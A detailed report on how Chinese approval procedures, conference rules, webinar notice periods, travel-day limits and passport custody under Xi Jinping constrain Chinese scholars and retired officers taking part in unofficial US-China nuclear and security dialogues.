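# Limits on Chinese participation in unofficial dialogues under Xi Jinping

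## What unofficial dialogues are and who takes part for China

Unofficial dialogues between China and the United States are meetings at which scholars, retired officers and former diplomats from both countries discuss security problems without the authority to commit their governments. Serving officials sometimes join, on the understanding that they speak only for themselves. Participants have discussed nuclear weapons, Taiwan, missile defense, crisis management and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Since Xi Jinping became leader of the Chinese Communist Party in November 2012, Chinese authorities have tightened the rules on meeting foreigners, travelling abroad and handling information. It is hard to establish whether those rules explain why Chinese participants now seem to say less, partly because the Chinese state supervised such meetings well before Xi.

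David Santoro wrote in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (2022) that the two governments had never held a dedicated official dialogue on strategic nuclear issues, which left the subject mostly to experts in unofficial meetings. Santoro is president of the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu that ran the main series of these meetings for most of the time it was held, and much of what outsiders know about the series comes from him.

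### The three tracks

Organisers classify meetings by who takes part. Track 1 means talks between officials acting for their governments. On 6 November 2023, for example, Sun Xiaobo, the director-general for arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, met Mallory Stewart, a US assistant secretary of state, in Washington. It was the first such meeting on nuclear arms control in nearly five years, and it ended without a specific result or a date for the next one, according to *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023). In September 2026 the two governments also agreed on a Track 1 channel for artificial intelligence, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

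Track 1.5 dialogues mix outside experts with serving officials or officers who attend in a private capacity. The standard example is the China–US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, which met in Beijing and Hawaii from 2004 until the American side suspended it in 2019. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) lists think-tank experts, retired officials and military leaders among its regulars, along with government officials and active-duty military personnel. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's office for weapons of mass destruction, paid for almost all of it.

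Track 2 dialogues do not include serving officials. In March 2024, about half a dozen American scholars and former officials met for two days in a Shanghai hotel with Chinese scholars and analysts, several of them former officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The US State Department knew about the meeting but did not take part, according to *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024), a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

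The line between Track 1.5 and Track 2 is loose. Michael Wheeler of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, reviewed the nuclear meetings for a study that Congress had ordered. In *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, Wheeler (2014) found no hard rule for telling the two tracks apart, and noted that the Beijing and Hawaii series started as Track 2 and became Track 1.5 as more officials attended. The labels fit China especially badly because a participant can be both a scholar and an officer. Yao Yunzhu, one of the best-known Chinese experts on nuclear strategy, often attended Track 2 meetings while she was a major general in the PLA and ran a research centre at its Academy of Military Science.

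### How a dialogue is meant to work

The host institutions, one on each side, agree on an agenda and each invite a delegation. Both sides then prepare. American organisers of the nuclear series coordinated each round in advance with the Pentagon's policy office and the State Department. Chinese participants told the Americans they held regular coordination sessions of their own.

The organisers open by announcing that everyone speaks in a private capacity and that nobody may quote a participant by name. Formal papers and plenary sessions follow, then small groups, meals and talk in the corridors. Santoro and Gromoll valued these sidebar conversations highly because people used them to explain what they had meant in the plenary sessions.

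The private capacity matters because if an official proposes an idea in formal talks, the other side will treat it as an offer, or at least a signal. A retired ambassador can propose the same idea and see how the other side reacts, and his government can ignore it afterwards. Practitioners at the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) call this a trial balloon.

An exchange on missile defense shows how these dialogues work. China has long feared that American interceptors could stop the few Chinese missiles that would survive a first strike. At the Beijing round of November 2010, Hu Side, a former director of the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons, made a proposal on the subject. Linton Brooks, a retired American ambassador, built on it in Hawaii the following year by suggesting that government technical experts from both countries spend several days together working out what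 the American system could do against Chinese missiles. In Track 1 talks, that would have been a serious offer, and the US government would have had to debate it internally first.

Participants report back after the meetings. The American organisers briefed government staffs in Washington and the military commands responsible for the Pacific and for nuclear forces. Less is known about how Chinese participants report back. Xiaoyu Pu, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, Reno, writes in Good Authority that scholars pass advice to decision makers through publications, seminars and internal reports. Wheeler says Americans do not know how the party apparatus monitors or steers participation beyond routine steps, such as reviewing prepared remarks. Officials can also make requests of participants before a meeting. Pentagon and White House officials asked the American participants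 to sound out the Chinese side before retired officers from both countries met in Beijing in November 2023, according to The Wire China, a business magazine.

Unofficial dialogues work slowly. Santoro and Gromoll estimate that the nuclear series needed three to five years before Chinese participants spoke with some confidence. Participants spent much of that time on vocabulary. Chinese experts understood "deterrence" as something close to blackmail, so Americans unintentionally alarmed them by talking about strengthening it.

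The two sides also came for different things. Americans mostly explained documents that Washington had already published, such as its periodic reviews of nuclear policy. China publishes far less, so the American sponsors were paying mainly for what Chinese participants would add to the public record. When a Chinese delegation only repeats that record, the American side learns little new.

### How to recognise candor

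Candor here means saying more than the published official position. It is better judged by behavior that a note-taker could record than by the word "candid", which communiqués apply to almost anything. Both governments described the official talks of November 2023 as candid, in-depth and constructive, but a senior American official then told Reuters, "I wouldn't say we learned anything new from them". *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026), an item from China's state news agency, Xinhua, uses the same three adjectives for a meeting in August 2026.

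Open disagreement inside a delegation is the easiest to spot. Santoro and Gromoll saw Chinese participants begin to question one another in the late 2000s, after several rounds of keeping to the party line, and this then became a regular feature. In *The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue*, Haggard (2024) also traces some of the more interesting exchanges at that Track 1.5 forum, which has met since 1993, to disputes between members of one delegation.

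A participant may also disclose that Beijing has not settled a question. In the nuclear series, these disclosures ranged from remarks that research was under way to accounts of policy debates at the highest levels. According to the American report on the June 2011 meeting in Honolulu, participants talked more about internal deliberations there than at any earlier meeting in Hawaii or Beijing, including deliberations on the shape of China's nuclear force and the conditions under which China might join arms control negotiations.

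Tabletop exercises, in which each side plays out an imagined crisis move by move, best show how willing participants are to discuss hypotheticals. Santoro and Gromoll found that Chinese participants spoke more freely in these games and in small groups than in plenary sessions.

Chinese participants also sometimes give answers that go beyond published policy, and these are more informative than restatements of it. China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. When an American working group visited Beijing in September 2012, one Chinese expert hinted that the pledge might carry conditions, particularly if an enemy used conventional weapons to destroy China's ability to retaliate.

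Any of these signs can mislead. Wheeler thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to know how far a quarrel in a meeting reflected a real debate in Beijing, and a delegation could stage a quarrel or plant a disclosure. The records also come mostly from the American side, often from people with a stake in the meetings. Santoro, for example, helped organise the series he later assessed, and the same agency funded both the series and the assessment.

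These signs are still of some use, as the Shanghai meeting of 2024 shows. Santoro summed up the Chinese message there as "Nothing has changed, business as usual", and he and another American delegate said that the Chinese side did not discuss the specifics of its nuclear modernisation. One Chinese delegate, however, pointed to studies suggesting that China's weapons were still vulnerable to an American strike. This might count as admitting doubt, but Beijing also uses that vulnerability to argue for building more weapons. The meeting scores low by these measures, but it was a single meeting after a five-year gap, and the early rounds of the 2000s would have scored low too.

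### Who comes for China

Wheeler wrote in 2014 that all the Chinese institutions in the nuclear meetings had some affiliation with national security organisations. The table draws mainly on his list. Some of the ties rest on reports that the institutions do not advertise, especially the tie to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service.

| Chinese body | Tie to the state | Part in the dialogues |
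|---|---|---|
| China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies | Former military officers founded it; close to the PLA | Co-hosted the nuclear Track 1.5 series |
| China Arms Control and Disarmament Association | Foreign ministry | Co-hosted the same series; go-between for officials and foreigners |
| Academy of Military Science | The PLA's largest research organisation | Sent Yao Yunzhu |
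| National Defense University | Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA | An institute director, a retired admiral, led mid-level delegations |
| China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations | Reportedly the Ministry of State Security | Sends delegations to interview American analysts |
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | State Council, China's cabinet | Academic experts |
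| Chinese Scientists Group for Arms Control | Hu Side, from the nuclear weapons academy, chaired it | Counterpart to a committee of the US National Academies |
| Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan universities | State universities | Individual scholars |

People move between these categories. Li Bin, a familiar figure in the nuclear talks, was a physicist who worked in official nuclear weapons institutes and joined China's delegation to the test-ban treaty negotiations before he founded an arms control program at Tsinghua University. Retired diplomats take part in the most senior dialogues. Tang Jiaxuan, a former state councilor, co-chaired a high-level Track 2 dialogue with Henry Kissinger that began in October 2009, according to the state magazine Beijing Review (2023). From the late 2000s, officers from the force that operates China's land-based nuclear missiles also attended the nuclear series.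 They sat against the back wall at first and only later took places at the table.

The party itself can host unofficial dialogues. Its International Department, which handles the party's foreign relations, ran the August 2026 dialogue in Beijing jointly with the Asia Society, an American non-profit. About 40 people attended, including Chinese central and local government officials, academics and American business figures. The department's head, Liu Haixing, gave the keynote, and it is hard to say he did so in a private capacity. He urged both countries to enlarge their common interests (Feng, 2026, *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*).

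These participants were not independent of the state even before Xi Jinping took power. When the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association opened in 2001, Xinhua called it the country's first non-governmental organisation for disarmament, but a vice premier said at the ceremony that its job was to convey China's "principled stance and policy" to the outside world. University scholars have more distance from the state, but Pu notes that the government still shapes their research through funding, promotion and evaluation.

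American participants also face limits, and those still in government choose their words carefully. But Americans in these dialogues often disagree with one another, and groups critical of US policy, such as the Union of Concerned Scientists, convene their own Track 2 meetings. Wheeler's list of Chinese institutions includes no comparable group.

The amount of freedom Chinese participants have under state supervision can change, and it had already grown before Xi. In the early rounds of the 2000s, Chinese delegates arrived with stilted, prepared statements. By 2011 they were describing internal debates to foreigners. This report examines how much of that freedom remains under Xi and which measures reduced it.

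### The Xi-era measures in order

- **December 2012:** the party leadership's conduct rules for officials.
- **2013–2015:** rules on foreign travel and on conferences.
- **2020:** rules on webinars with foreign participants.
- **2023:** the revised counter-espionage law, adopted in April and in force from 1 July.

The dates of the rules only loosely match the American accounts of the nuclear talks. After Xi met Barack Obama at Sunnylands, California, in 2013, many Chinese participants told the Americans that they would recommend moving to official nuclear talks. As late as 2017, some prominent Chinese experts still spoke of a "constructive nuclear relationship". Santoro dates the sharp fall in the seniority and quality of Chinese delegations to 2018, three years or more after the early conduct, travel and conference rules and before the measures of 2020 and 2023. Either the early rules took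 years to have an effect, or something else also contributed.

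## How Chinese scholars get permission to meet foreigners

A scholar at a Chinese state university usually needs permission before joining an unofficial dialogue with Americans. Eric Siyi Zhang's *Chinese governance of International Academic Exchanges* (2022), a study for the LeidenAsiaCentre in the Netherlands, describes this procedure, called *shenpi* ("to review and approve"), as common practice in Chinese institutions of all kinds. An employee who plans an activity with foreign partners applies to the institution's international office, or sometimes to a government authority. Each activity needs its own approval, even if the foreign partners are the same.

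The procedure is older than Xi Jinping's rule. A State Council code of 1981 forbade personal relations with foreigners, although Zhang points out that most academic exchange since then could not have happened if anyone had applied it literally. In 2001 the education ministry let six universities, including Peking University, approve their own international conferences. It took that power back in 2007, five years before Xi became party leader. Zhang found that the list of activities needing approval has grown in recent years and now includes interviews with foreign media, events that foreigners organise inside China and, since 2020, webinars.

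### Who decides, and how early

Most of the written rules that outsiders can read come from universities, and they vary a good deal. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *上海交通大学外事活动管理办法* (2018), its rules on activities with foreigners, sets the notice period by type of visitor. Departments can themselves approve visits by deans and ordinary academics from foreign universities. For foreign officials, including diplomats posted in China, the host must give four weeks' notice, wait for consent from an authority above the university, and file a report within a week of the visit. The notice period is six weeks for foreign non-governmental organisations, organisations with a "complex background" and anyone connected with major international issues. Foreign journalists seeking campus interviews need the consent of the university's party propaganda department. Most members of an American delegation to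 a nuclear dialogue would probably need six weeks' notice, because such delegations consist largely of think-tank staff, retired officers and former diplomats.

Conferences take longer because the education ministry has to approve them. Peking University's *国关学院关于举办涉外会议的申报、审批流程* (2019) is a one-page guide for staff of its School of International Studies. Organisers there submit a plan in September of the year before the conference, apply in full six months ahead, and may start preparing only once the ministry has agreed. In principle they may not invite current or former foreign political figures, or serving foreign officials, military personnel or diplomats, unless they make a separate case to the university and the ministry. A Track 1.5 meeting with serving American officers therefore needs an exception, while a Track 2 meeting of scholars does not.

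The approval a meeting needs depends on its subject as well as its guest list. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *国际会议的界定*, a short set of definitions, classifies any meeting on China's "core interests" as a major conference, even if only two countries attend. The host must notify the ministry a year ahead, and the ministry then refers the meeting to the State Council.

Rules also differ on whether a meeting between two countries counts as an international conference. Peking University's *北京大学关于在华举办国际学术会议的规定* (2022) defines one as a meeting of three or more countries but applies the same rules to bilateral meetings. A provincial standard, *在我省举办国际会议界定标准*, exempts bilateral meetings from the conference procedure. The paperwork for a US–China dialogue can therefore differ greatly depending on who hosts it, though an exempt host would presumably still need approval to receive the visitors.

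| Activity | Who has the last word | Notice | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend a webinar that foreigners run | University | 15 days | Several universities, per Zhang |
| Receive foreign officials or diplomats | Authority above the university | 4 weeks | Shanghai Jiao Tong University |
| Receive NGO staff or visitors connected with major international issues | Authority above the university | 6 weeks | Shanghai Jiao Tong University |
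| Host an ordinary international conference | Education ministry | 4 months | Peking University |
| Host a conference at the School of International Studies | Education ministry | 6 months, after a plan the previous September | Peking University |
| Host a meeting on "core interests" | State Council | Plan 1 year ahead, application 6 months ahead | Shanghai Jiao Tong University |

These rules cover professors. Many delegates to the nuclear dialogues have come from the army's academies and the institute with reported ties to the Ministry of State Security, and those institutions may well have stricter rules.

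### One request, step by step

Suppose an American research institute invites a professor at Tsinghua University to a two-day dialogue on nuclear risk, with ten people on each side, and asks her to host it on campus in mid-September. The steps she would follow come from Tsinghua's *国际会议正式报批管理*, an online procedure for staff who want to hold an international conference, which at Tsinghua means a meeting with people from two or more countries.

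1. The professor cannot say yes. Before written approval arrives, nobody at Tsinghua may bid for an international conference, promise to hold one or hold one. An American foundation that wants a firm commitment before it pays may drop out at this point.

2. She works out the dates. Nuclear weapons almost certainly count as a sensitive subject, and for those Tsinghua must send the application to the ministry at least four months before anyone announces the meeting, however small it is. If the Americans want to announce on 1 June, the ministry needs the papers by 1 February and the university's international office needs them ten working days earlier, in mid-January. The meeting must also be in the annual plan already. If the idea came up in February, it is too late for September.

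3. She fills in the form. It requires the agenda, the name and employer of every participant, a description of any foreign organisation involved, and a statement on whether the meeting touches on secrets or sensitive issues. She must also explain how the programme and papers refer to Taiwan. She signs a secrecy pledge, and her department's secrecy officer countersigns it.

4. Three people in her department review the application in turn: a foreign-affairs clerk, the head of foreign affairs and the head of secrecy. Any of them can return it for changes or end it.

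5. The international office reviews it next and can ask other departments to co-sign, among them the office for the humanities and the propaganda department. The head of the international office then decides whether it goes forward. Counting the clerk who submits the papers, up to seven people inside the university can send the application back or end it.

6. The ministry decides. A late answer can do as much damage as a refusal.

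7. After approval, the title, theme, size, place and dates are fixed. To change any of them the professor has to apply again at least two months before the meeting. If a crisis breaks out in August and both sides would rather talk about that, they cannot formally change the theme.

The American guests' backgrounds can cause further delays. Tsinghua University's procedure for invitation letters (*短期境外专家邀请函申请/报备*) requires three months' notice to invite a former official of vice-ministerial rank or above, and an extra filing to invite staff of an NGO without an office in mainland China.

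The secrecy pledge also applies during the meeting. Organisers must keep track of what delegates say and promptly report leaks or sensitive content to the university's secrecy office. At conferences on sensitive subjects, Chinese delegates who submit a paper must also bring a certificate from their employer stating that the paper contains nothing secret or sensitive.

The professor would have less to do if she were only a guest. To attend a dialogue abroad, she would apply for a work trip, which Tsinghua has been able to approve itself since 2019. To attend one that a foreign organisation held in Beijing, she would need her employer's approval.

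### Webinars

Until 2020, Chinese scholars could join online events with foreigners without asking for approval. After the pandemic stopped almost all travel and moved academic meetings online, universities began to require approval 15 days ahead to attend a webinar and three months ahead to organise one. Zhang found notices in almost identical language from universities in different parts of the country, including Peking University and the University of Science and Technology of China, but no published order from the central government. He inferred that the authorities had probably coordinated the notices, which seems likely given the similar wording.

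Universities treat an online meeting with foreigners as a trip abroad. Staff at Beijing Normal University apply through the system that handles work trips, according to the university's guide for applicants, *教师因公参加境外线上国际会议申报指南* (2021). Tsinghua University's *在线会议申请流程* requires staff to explain why they need to take part, and the system automatically adds their party membership and place of household registration. The department's head of foreign affairs and then the international office must approve the application.

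Zhang notes that some online events open registration less than fifteen days in advance, so a scholar who follows the rules cannot attend. The requirement took effect when video calls were almost the only way for Chinese and American experts to meet. Peking University has since relaxed one part of it. Its 2022 rules require one month's notice to organise an online conference, although organisers must also appoint someone to control how many people attend and who they are.

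### Jia Qingguo's proposals

The most detailed public complaint about the system comes from Jia Qingguo, a former dean of Peking University's School of International Studies and a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), an advisory body whose members submit policy proposals. In March 2021 he told the CPPCC that the management of scholars' contacts with foreigners had gone beyond reasonable limits. Some institutes, he wrote, made scholars get approval before any meeting with a foreigner, barred them from going alone, required a detailed record of the conversation afterwards, and allowed no more than two meetings a year with the same foreigner.

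English accounts differ on the rule that scholars must not meet foreigners alone. The South China Morning Post's *China’s restrictions on overseas academic exchanges ‘could harm policy’* reports that institutes require "the approval of two persons", which suggests that two managers must sign. Zhang quotes the Chinese, 两个人以上同行, which means that two or more people must go together. He paraphrases this as requiring at least two Chinese colleagues to be present, but the Chinese does not specify whether the scholar counts as one of the two. Under either reading, the rule calls for a witness rather than a second signature.

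The limit of two meetings a year with the same foreigner could hurt a standing dialogue more than the other requirements would. Two rounds in a year would use up a scholar's allowance with each American delegate, so the scholar could not also have lunch with one who was visiting Beijing. Chinese participants in the nuclear series opened up only after years of repeated meetings.

Zhang warns that Jia's examples are anecdotal and do not show a systematic practice. He adds that Jia, a scholar of international relations, probably drew on his own experience and that of his peers, and that natural scientists may see much less of this. The warning matters less for security dialogues than for Chinese universities as a whole, because international relations scholars are among those who attend the dialogues. Jia did not name any institutes with these rules, and how many have them is still unknown.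 He also left the examples out of the article he published the next month, *Have good academic exchanges and tell good Chinese stories* (Jia 2021), where he complained only in general terms that some departments had widened the range of contacts that need approval and made them harder to arrange.

Jia Qingguo wanted think tanks and institutes to approve conferences themselves and to keep strict approval only for the few scholars with access to confidential information. He argued that advisers who do not meet foreigners give the government worse advice. According to the South China Morning Post, some Chinese policy advisers and observers blamed the restrictions for Beijing's failure to see how far opinion in Washington had hardened before the trade war. Backer (2021), in *Jia Qingguo--Report to CPPCC on Restrictions to Academic Exchanges*, thought some reform of the procedure was likely but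 doubted it would much reduce state management of these contacts.

Jia raised the subject again three years later, at the CPPCC session of March 2024. Zichen Wang's *Jia Qingguo calls on Beijing to relax control* translates the new proposal without dating it; the date comes from The Diplomat's *Why Can't China Attract Students From Developed Countries Anymore?* (2024). This time Jia named retired officials as well as scholars. He listed excessive restrictions on travelling abroad, attending international conferences, giving interviews and meeting foreign diplomats in China, and said that superiors rarely approved interviews with foreign journalists. He asked the authorities to cut restrictions on Track 2 exchanges specifically. Under his proposal, most scholars would only have to register their contacts, while those in leadership positions who often handle confidential information would still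 need strict approval.

Jia presents looser rules as a way to "tell China's story well", one of Xi's slogans, and suggests that officials brief the people who often meet foreigners so that they explain policy better. This argument probably had the best chance of succeeding at the CPPCC. It also means that Beijing could adopt the whole proposal and send more Chinese participants to dialogues without letting them depart further from the official position.

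### Who takes the blame

Jia's 2024 proposal also explains why a manager might refuse a harmless meeting. Managers get no praise for approving hundreds of useful contacts but are held responsible if one goes wrong. The safe course is therefore to approve few or none, even without an order from Beijing to reduce contact.

University rules spread responsibility widely. China University of Mining and Technology's rules on foreign guests (2024) give the main responsibility to the unit that sends the invitation, which must check that the visit is necessary and genuine. Peking University gives the main responsibility for a conference to its host, who must also find out in advance what participants will discuss. The China Association for Science and Technology's *中国科协国际合作部关于进一步规范在华举办国际会议申报工作的通知* (2023), a notice to the scientific societies it oversees, classes a conference application as a "major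 matter" that the leadership of the applying body must decide collectively. Deciding collectively protects each leader a little, but it also gives each of them a chance to object.

Scholars have little to gain either. Zhang cites Wang Wen of Renmin University, who says that foreign contacts do not count in Chinese academics' career evaluations, and that peers, officials and social media users at home may attack what a scholar says abroad. Chen Wenling, an economist at a Beijing think tank, proposed in December 2020 that the authorities tolerate some mistakes in such remarks. Jia proposes holding the individuals concerned responsible, rather than the approver, when an approved meeting goes wrong. This would probably produce more approvals, but it would also shift the risk onto the participants, who might then be more careful.

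### Delegation and the anti-corruption campaign

The education ministry loosened some controls in late 2019, giving 49 more universities the power to approve their own staff's overseas travel, according to Prest's *Chinese Ministry of Education delegates more autonomy to 49 universities* (2019), an analysis for the British Council. Another 26 already had this power, so the change extended it to all 75 universities directly under the ministry. It did not extend to provincial institutions. Under CZIE's *因公出访人员手册* (2021), a handbook for staff of a provincial college, applications for work trips still go to the provincial government's foreign affairs office.

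Zhang gives the reform some credit but notes that it did not cover conferences. The School of International Studies guide of December 2019 still requires ministry approval for those. He also cautions that a university with the power to approve may be no more lenient than the ministry was, because some administrators see paperwork as protection against risk. The pandemic stopped travel within months, so the reform went untested for years.

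Several of the restrictions also began as measures against corruption. In December 2012, a month after Xi took over the party, the Politburo adopted the "eight-point regulation", a set of conduct rules meant to curb extravagance among officials. It called for fewer meetings, and for foreign visits only where diplomacy required them. In 2013, the education ministry ordered that international conferences be approved only if they met important needs of the institution or of Chinese diplomacy, and that those run by foreign NGOs be strictly limited. In 2015, it issued a notice on work trips whose stated purpose was to carry out the eight-point regulation. The notice capped the length of trips and the size of delegations. It also barred staff from taking their spouses along or getting invitation letters through agencies, rules plainly aimed at junkets.

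University documents show a similar origin. Beijing Foreign Studies University's *北京外国语大学外宾接待经费管理办法* (2016), which covers spending on foreign guests, cites the party and government regulations against waste. The University of Jinan's *济南大学因公出国管理暂行规定* (2014) bases its rules for official travel abroad on a 2012 central document that the party's discipline commission and other bodies drew up. That document was number 5 in that year's series, which suggests it came out well before Xi took office in November.

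The anti-corruption explanation fits the rules on travel and hospitality but not others. Universities extended the approval requirement to webinars, which cost almost nothing beyond the registration fees that Tsinghua's procedure lists as the main expense, and their notices focus on secrecy. Saving money also cannot explain a limit on how often a scholar meets the same foreigner. Concerns about corruption and foreign influence also overlap in the institutions that enforce the rules. In 2014 the discipline commission, which investigates corruption, accused the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences of letting foreign forces infiltrate it ideologically. Zhang concludes that Beijing wants exchange on Chinese terms, not less exchange. He may be right about the intention, since official plans of 2015 and 2020 both promised simpler procedures, but a scholar who cannot get a signature in time still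 misses the meeting.

### Rules on paper and rules in force

An American visitor's account suggests that enforcement can matter more than the text of the rules. In an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, he describes flying to China for a conference on security disputes that he had attended two years before. When he landed, his host told him that the school needed higher-level approval to receive any foreigners. Only Chinese academics could take part, and the host cancelled the visitor's other talk, planned for the next day. He later heard that organisers had always needed this approval but had routinely ignored the requirement. The article is undated, but the American visa cancellations it discusses place it around spring 2019.

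This is one person's secondhand account, but it fits the decline that Santoro saw in the nuclear series in 2018 better than the dates of the rules do. Officials could have contributed to that decline by starting to enforce old requirements around then, without issuing new ones. Shanghai Jiao Tong University revised its contact rules in November 2018, replacing, among others, a 2007 regulation on secrecy in dealings with foreigners. The university's *上海交通大学外宾接待经费管理办法* (2025), a revision of its budget rules for foreign guests, still cited the 2018 rules as a basis in May 2025.

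## Travel limits on scholars, retired officers and officials

China requires a scholar with permission to attend a dialogue abroad to keep the trip within a set length and travel on the right passport. The scholar must also be allowed into the host country, and for a meeting in Honolulu or Washington, American officials make that decision.

### Five days for one country

The education ministry's 2015 notice on work trips allows five days abroad for a visit to one country, eight for two and ten for three, according to Zhang. It limits groups to six people. The notice makes a few exceptions, for example where there is no direct flight from China. It also bars staff from accepting invitations from foreign embassies in China or from organisations of overseas Chinese.

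The five days include travel time. The 2024 travel rules of Nankai University, a state university in Tianjin, *南开大学因公出国（境）管理办法*, count both the day of leaving China and the day of return, based on border records. Peking University's notice to its staff, *关于进一步加强因公临时出访管理、严格遵守外事纪律的通知*, uses the same count.

The five-day limit leaves time for two days of talks in Hawaii. Honolulu is 18 hours behind Beijing, and the journey takes perhaps 14 hours with a connection. A delegate who leaves Beijing on Monday evening lands on Monday afternoon, local time. He meets the Americans on Tuesday and Wednesday, flies out on Thursday morning and reaches Beijing on Friday evening, the fifth day. A third day of talks would delay his return to Saturday, breaking the limit. For a meeting in Geneva, he could leave on Monday, attend three days of talks and return on Friday, because the flight is shorter and he does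 not lose a day at the date line on the way home.

Most unofficial meetings are short enough for a delegate with a five-day travel limit. According to *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, a typical Track 2 meeting lasts one or two days. But Chinese and American experts told CSIS that they valued longer gatherings because people relax and talk more easily. CSIS and the Brookings Institution therefore ran a four-day dialogue on farming and climate in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024, with time for walks and visits to the town. Attending all of it from China takes at least six days, so a delegate with a five-day limit would have to leave early.

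The limit on numbers also complicates the nuclear dialogues because Chinese delegations to them came from several institutions. Nankai limits its own groups to five people, or six if the university's president or party secretary leads, and forbids staff to avoid the limit by splitting a group into separate applications. A delegation from several institutions needs an organiser in the central government, or a body under it with the power to approve foreign trips. The organiser must then ask each university to release its scholar. An American host can invite any professors it likes, but they can travel together only if such a body agrees to organise the trip.

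### Who the limits still bind

The numerical limits in the 2015 notice no longer apply to most professors. In 2016 the general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council circulated guidance that separated academic trips from other official travel. The British Council reported that Chinese academics had often waited a long time for a ministry to approve their travel, and that the reforms were aimed at academics and researchers, not officials or administrative staff.

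Universities have applied the guidance differently, especially to professors who also hold a leadership post. Beijing Normal University's staff FAQ, *因公出访常见问题答疑* (2026), keeps the numerical limits for academics ranked deputy division head or higher, which would normally include deputy deans. Nankai exempts deans and other academic leaders when they travel as scholars.

| Traveller | Nankai University | Beijing Normal University |
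|---|---|---|
| Professor without a leadership post | As long as the academic task needs | As long as the academic task needs |
| Professor who is also a dean | As long as the academic task needs; 30 days or more usually in the vacation | Numerical limits on countries, days and group size |
| Administrator | 5, 8 or 10 days for general visits; by need, "strictly controlled", for conferences in their field | Numerical limits on every trip |

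American organisers most want to invite people like deans of international relations schools. A dean from Nankai could have stayed in Bellagio to the end, but one from Beijing Normal probably could not have.

A dialogue also has to count as academic. Nankai's list of academic activities covers research, academic visits and important international academic conferences, while general exchanges between institutions are treated as administrative. Neither university's text mentions unofficial security dialogues, so the staff who process the application presumably decide how to classify them. At Beijing Normal, a trip that combines academic and administrative purposes falls under the stricter rule, so a dean who attends a nuclear dialogue and then visits a partner university may get less time for both.

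Other Nankai rules could stop a trip to the United States altogether. Applications that involve important sensitive questions, or travel to sensitive countries, go to higher authorities. Departments should also avoid sending people abroad around a host country's general election, when Chinese analysts might have the most reason to talk to Americans about what comes next. South China University of Technology, in its *华南理工大学因公临时出国（境）管理办法* (2016), tells staff to be selective about which conference invitations they accept.

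The trip limits are also a weak explanation for the decline that Santoro saw in the nuclear talks, because the 2016 guidance had freed most scholars from them two years earlier. The limits still applied to officials, but officials had already been travelling under tight rules for several years by then.

### What a delegate may do on the trip

Limits on what delegates do abroad may affect candor more than the limit on days. At Nankai, members of a group may not leave it without permission, and "substantive" official activity must fill at least two-thirds of the time abroad. An evening walk with an American counterpart might not count as leaving the group, but the rule gives a cautious delegate a reason to decline, and walks like those in Bellagio would have been hard to list as official business.

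Delegates also cannot easily change their plans. A Nankai scholar who wants to add a city or stay longer must cancel the approved trip and apply again before leaving. Peking University reminds staff that party rules punish extending a stay or changing the route without permission if this causes harm or financial loss. Those mainly responsible receive a warning or, in serious cases, lose their party posts. A party member attending a dialogue in Honolulu would therefore have to refuse an American delegate's suggestion to go on to Washington to meet a colleague.

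Before the trip, the department posts the delegate's name, position, itinerary, invitation letter and budget for at least five working days. It may skip this where the trip must stay secret. Within 30 days of the return, the department publishes a trip report, holds a talk with the travellers and files a record of it. Delegates therefore know during the meeting that they will have to account for it. The rules do not make clear what the department asks in these talks or whether security officials see the record.

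### Passports and exit papers

Chinese state employees use separate passports for work and private travel, and can get the work passport only for an approved trip. At Nankai University, the international office keeps ordinary work passports, and the Tianjin city government keeps diplomatic and service passports. Travellers must return the passport within seven days of coming back. If they don't, the university can suspend their applications and start disciplinary action.

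Scholars cannot simply avoid these limits by travelling on a private passport. Nankai forbids using one for work trips except in listed cases, such as stays of 90 days or more. Scholars outside these cases must apply in writing and get the agreement of their department head, the party organisation department or the personnel office, and a university leader. The university pays no expenses for a trip without approval, and carrying both passports abroad is also an offence. Shanghai University of Finance and Economics gives a similar warning in *执行因公出访活动需注意的问题*, especially to staff who are division heads or above.

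The published travel rules establish central custody only for work passports. Nankai's rules leave custody of private passports to the university's organisation and personnel departments and do not state who must hand one in. An employer who holds a scholar's private passport can also stop him from taking a holiday abroad or attending a dialogue unofficially at his own expense.

People with access to secrets face further checks. Nankai also requires them to register and apply under its secrecy rules. Wuhan University's *武汉大学因公临时出国（境）审批与管理办法* (2019) has two offices, including the secrecy committee's office, keep a record of their work trips. These checks probably affect nuclear dialogues, which involve weapons scientists, more than most academic exchange.

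Chinese travellers are subject to China's exit controls even when their destination does not require a visa. Beijing Normal University staff who use a work passport for these trips need an exit certificate from the education ministry, and the university warns that border officers will turn back anyone without one. Staff should apply for it at least a week ahead.

### Retired officers and former officials

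Retirement makes it easier for Americans to treat a Chinese officer as a private participant, but it can also leave him without an institution to send him abroad. Nankai in principle does not process work trips for retired staff, who must hand in their work passports within five working days of leaving. Retired professors whom it rehires may make only academic trips, and it decides case by case whether a trip is really necessary. China University of Petroleum's *加强和改进教学科研人员因公临时出国工作实施细则* (2017) treats a rehired retiree as research staff only while he is listed as a researcher on an unfinished project.

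These rules bind universities, not the PLA or the foreign ministry, but they matter for retired officers who take university posts. Yao Yunzhu retired from the PLA as a major general in 2016 and later joined the academic committee of a security centre at Tsinghua University. Such a post may give a retired officer an employer to apply through, depending on whether the university counts advisers as staff.

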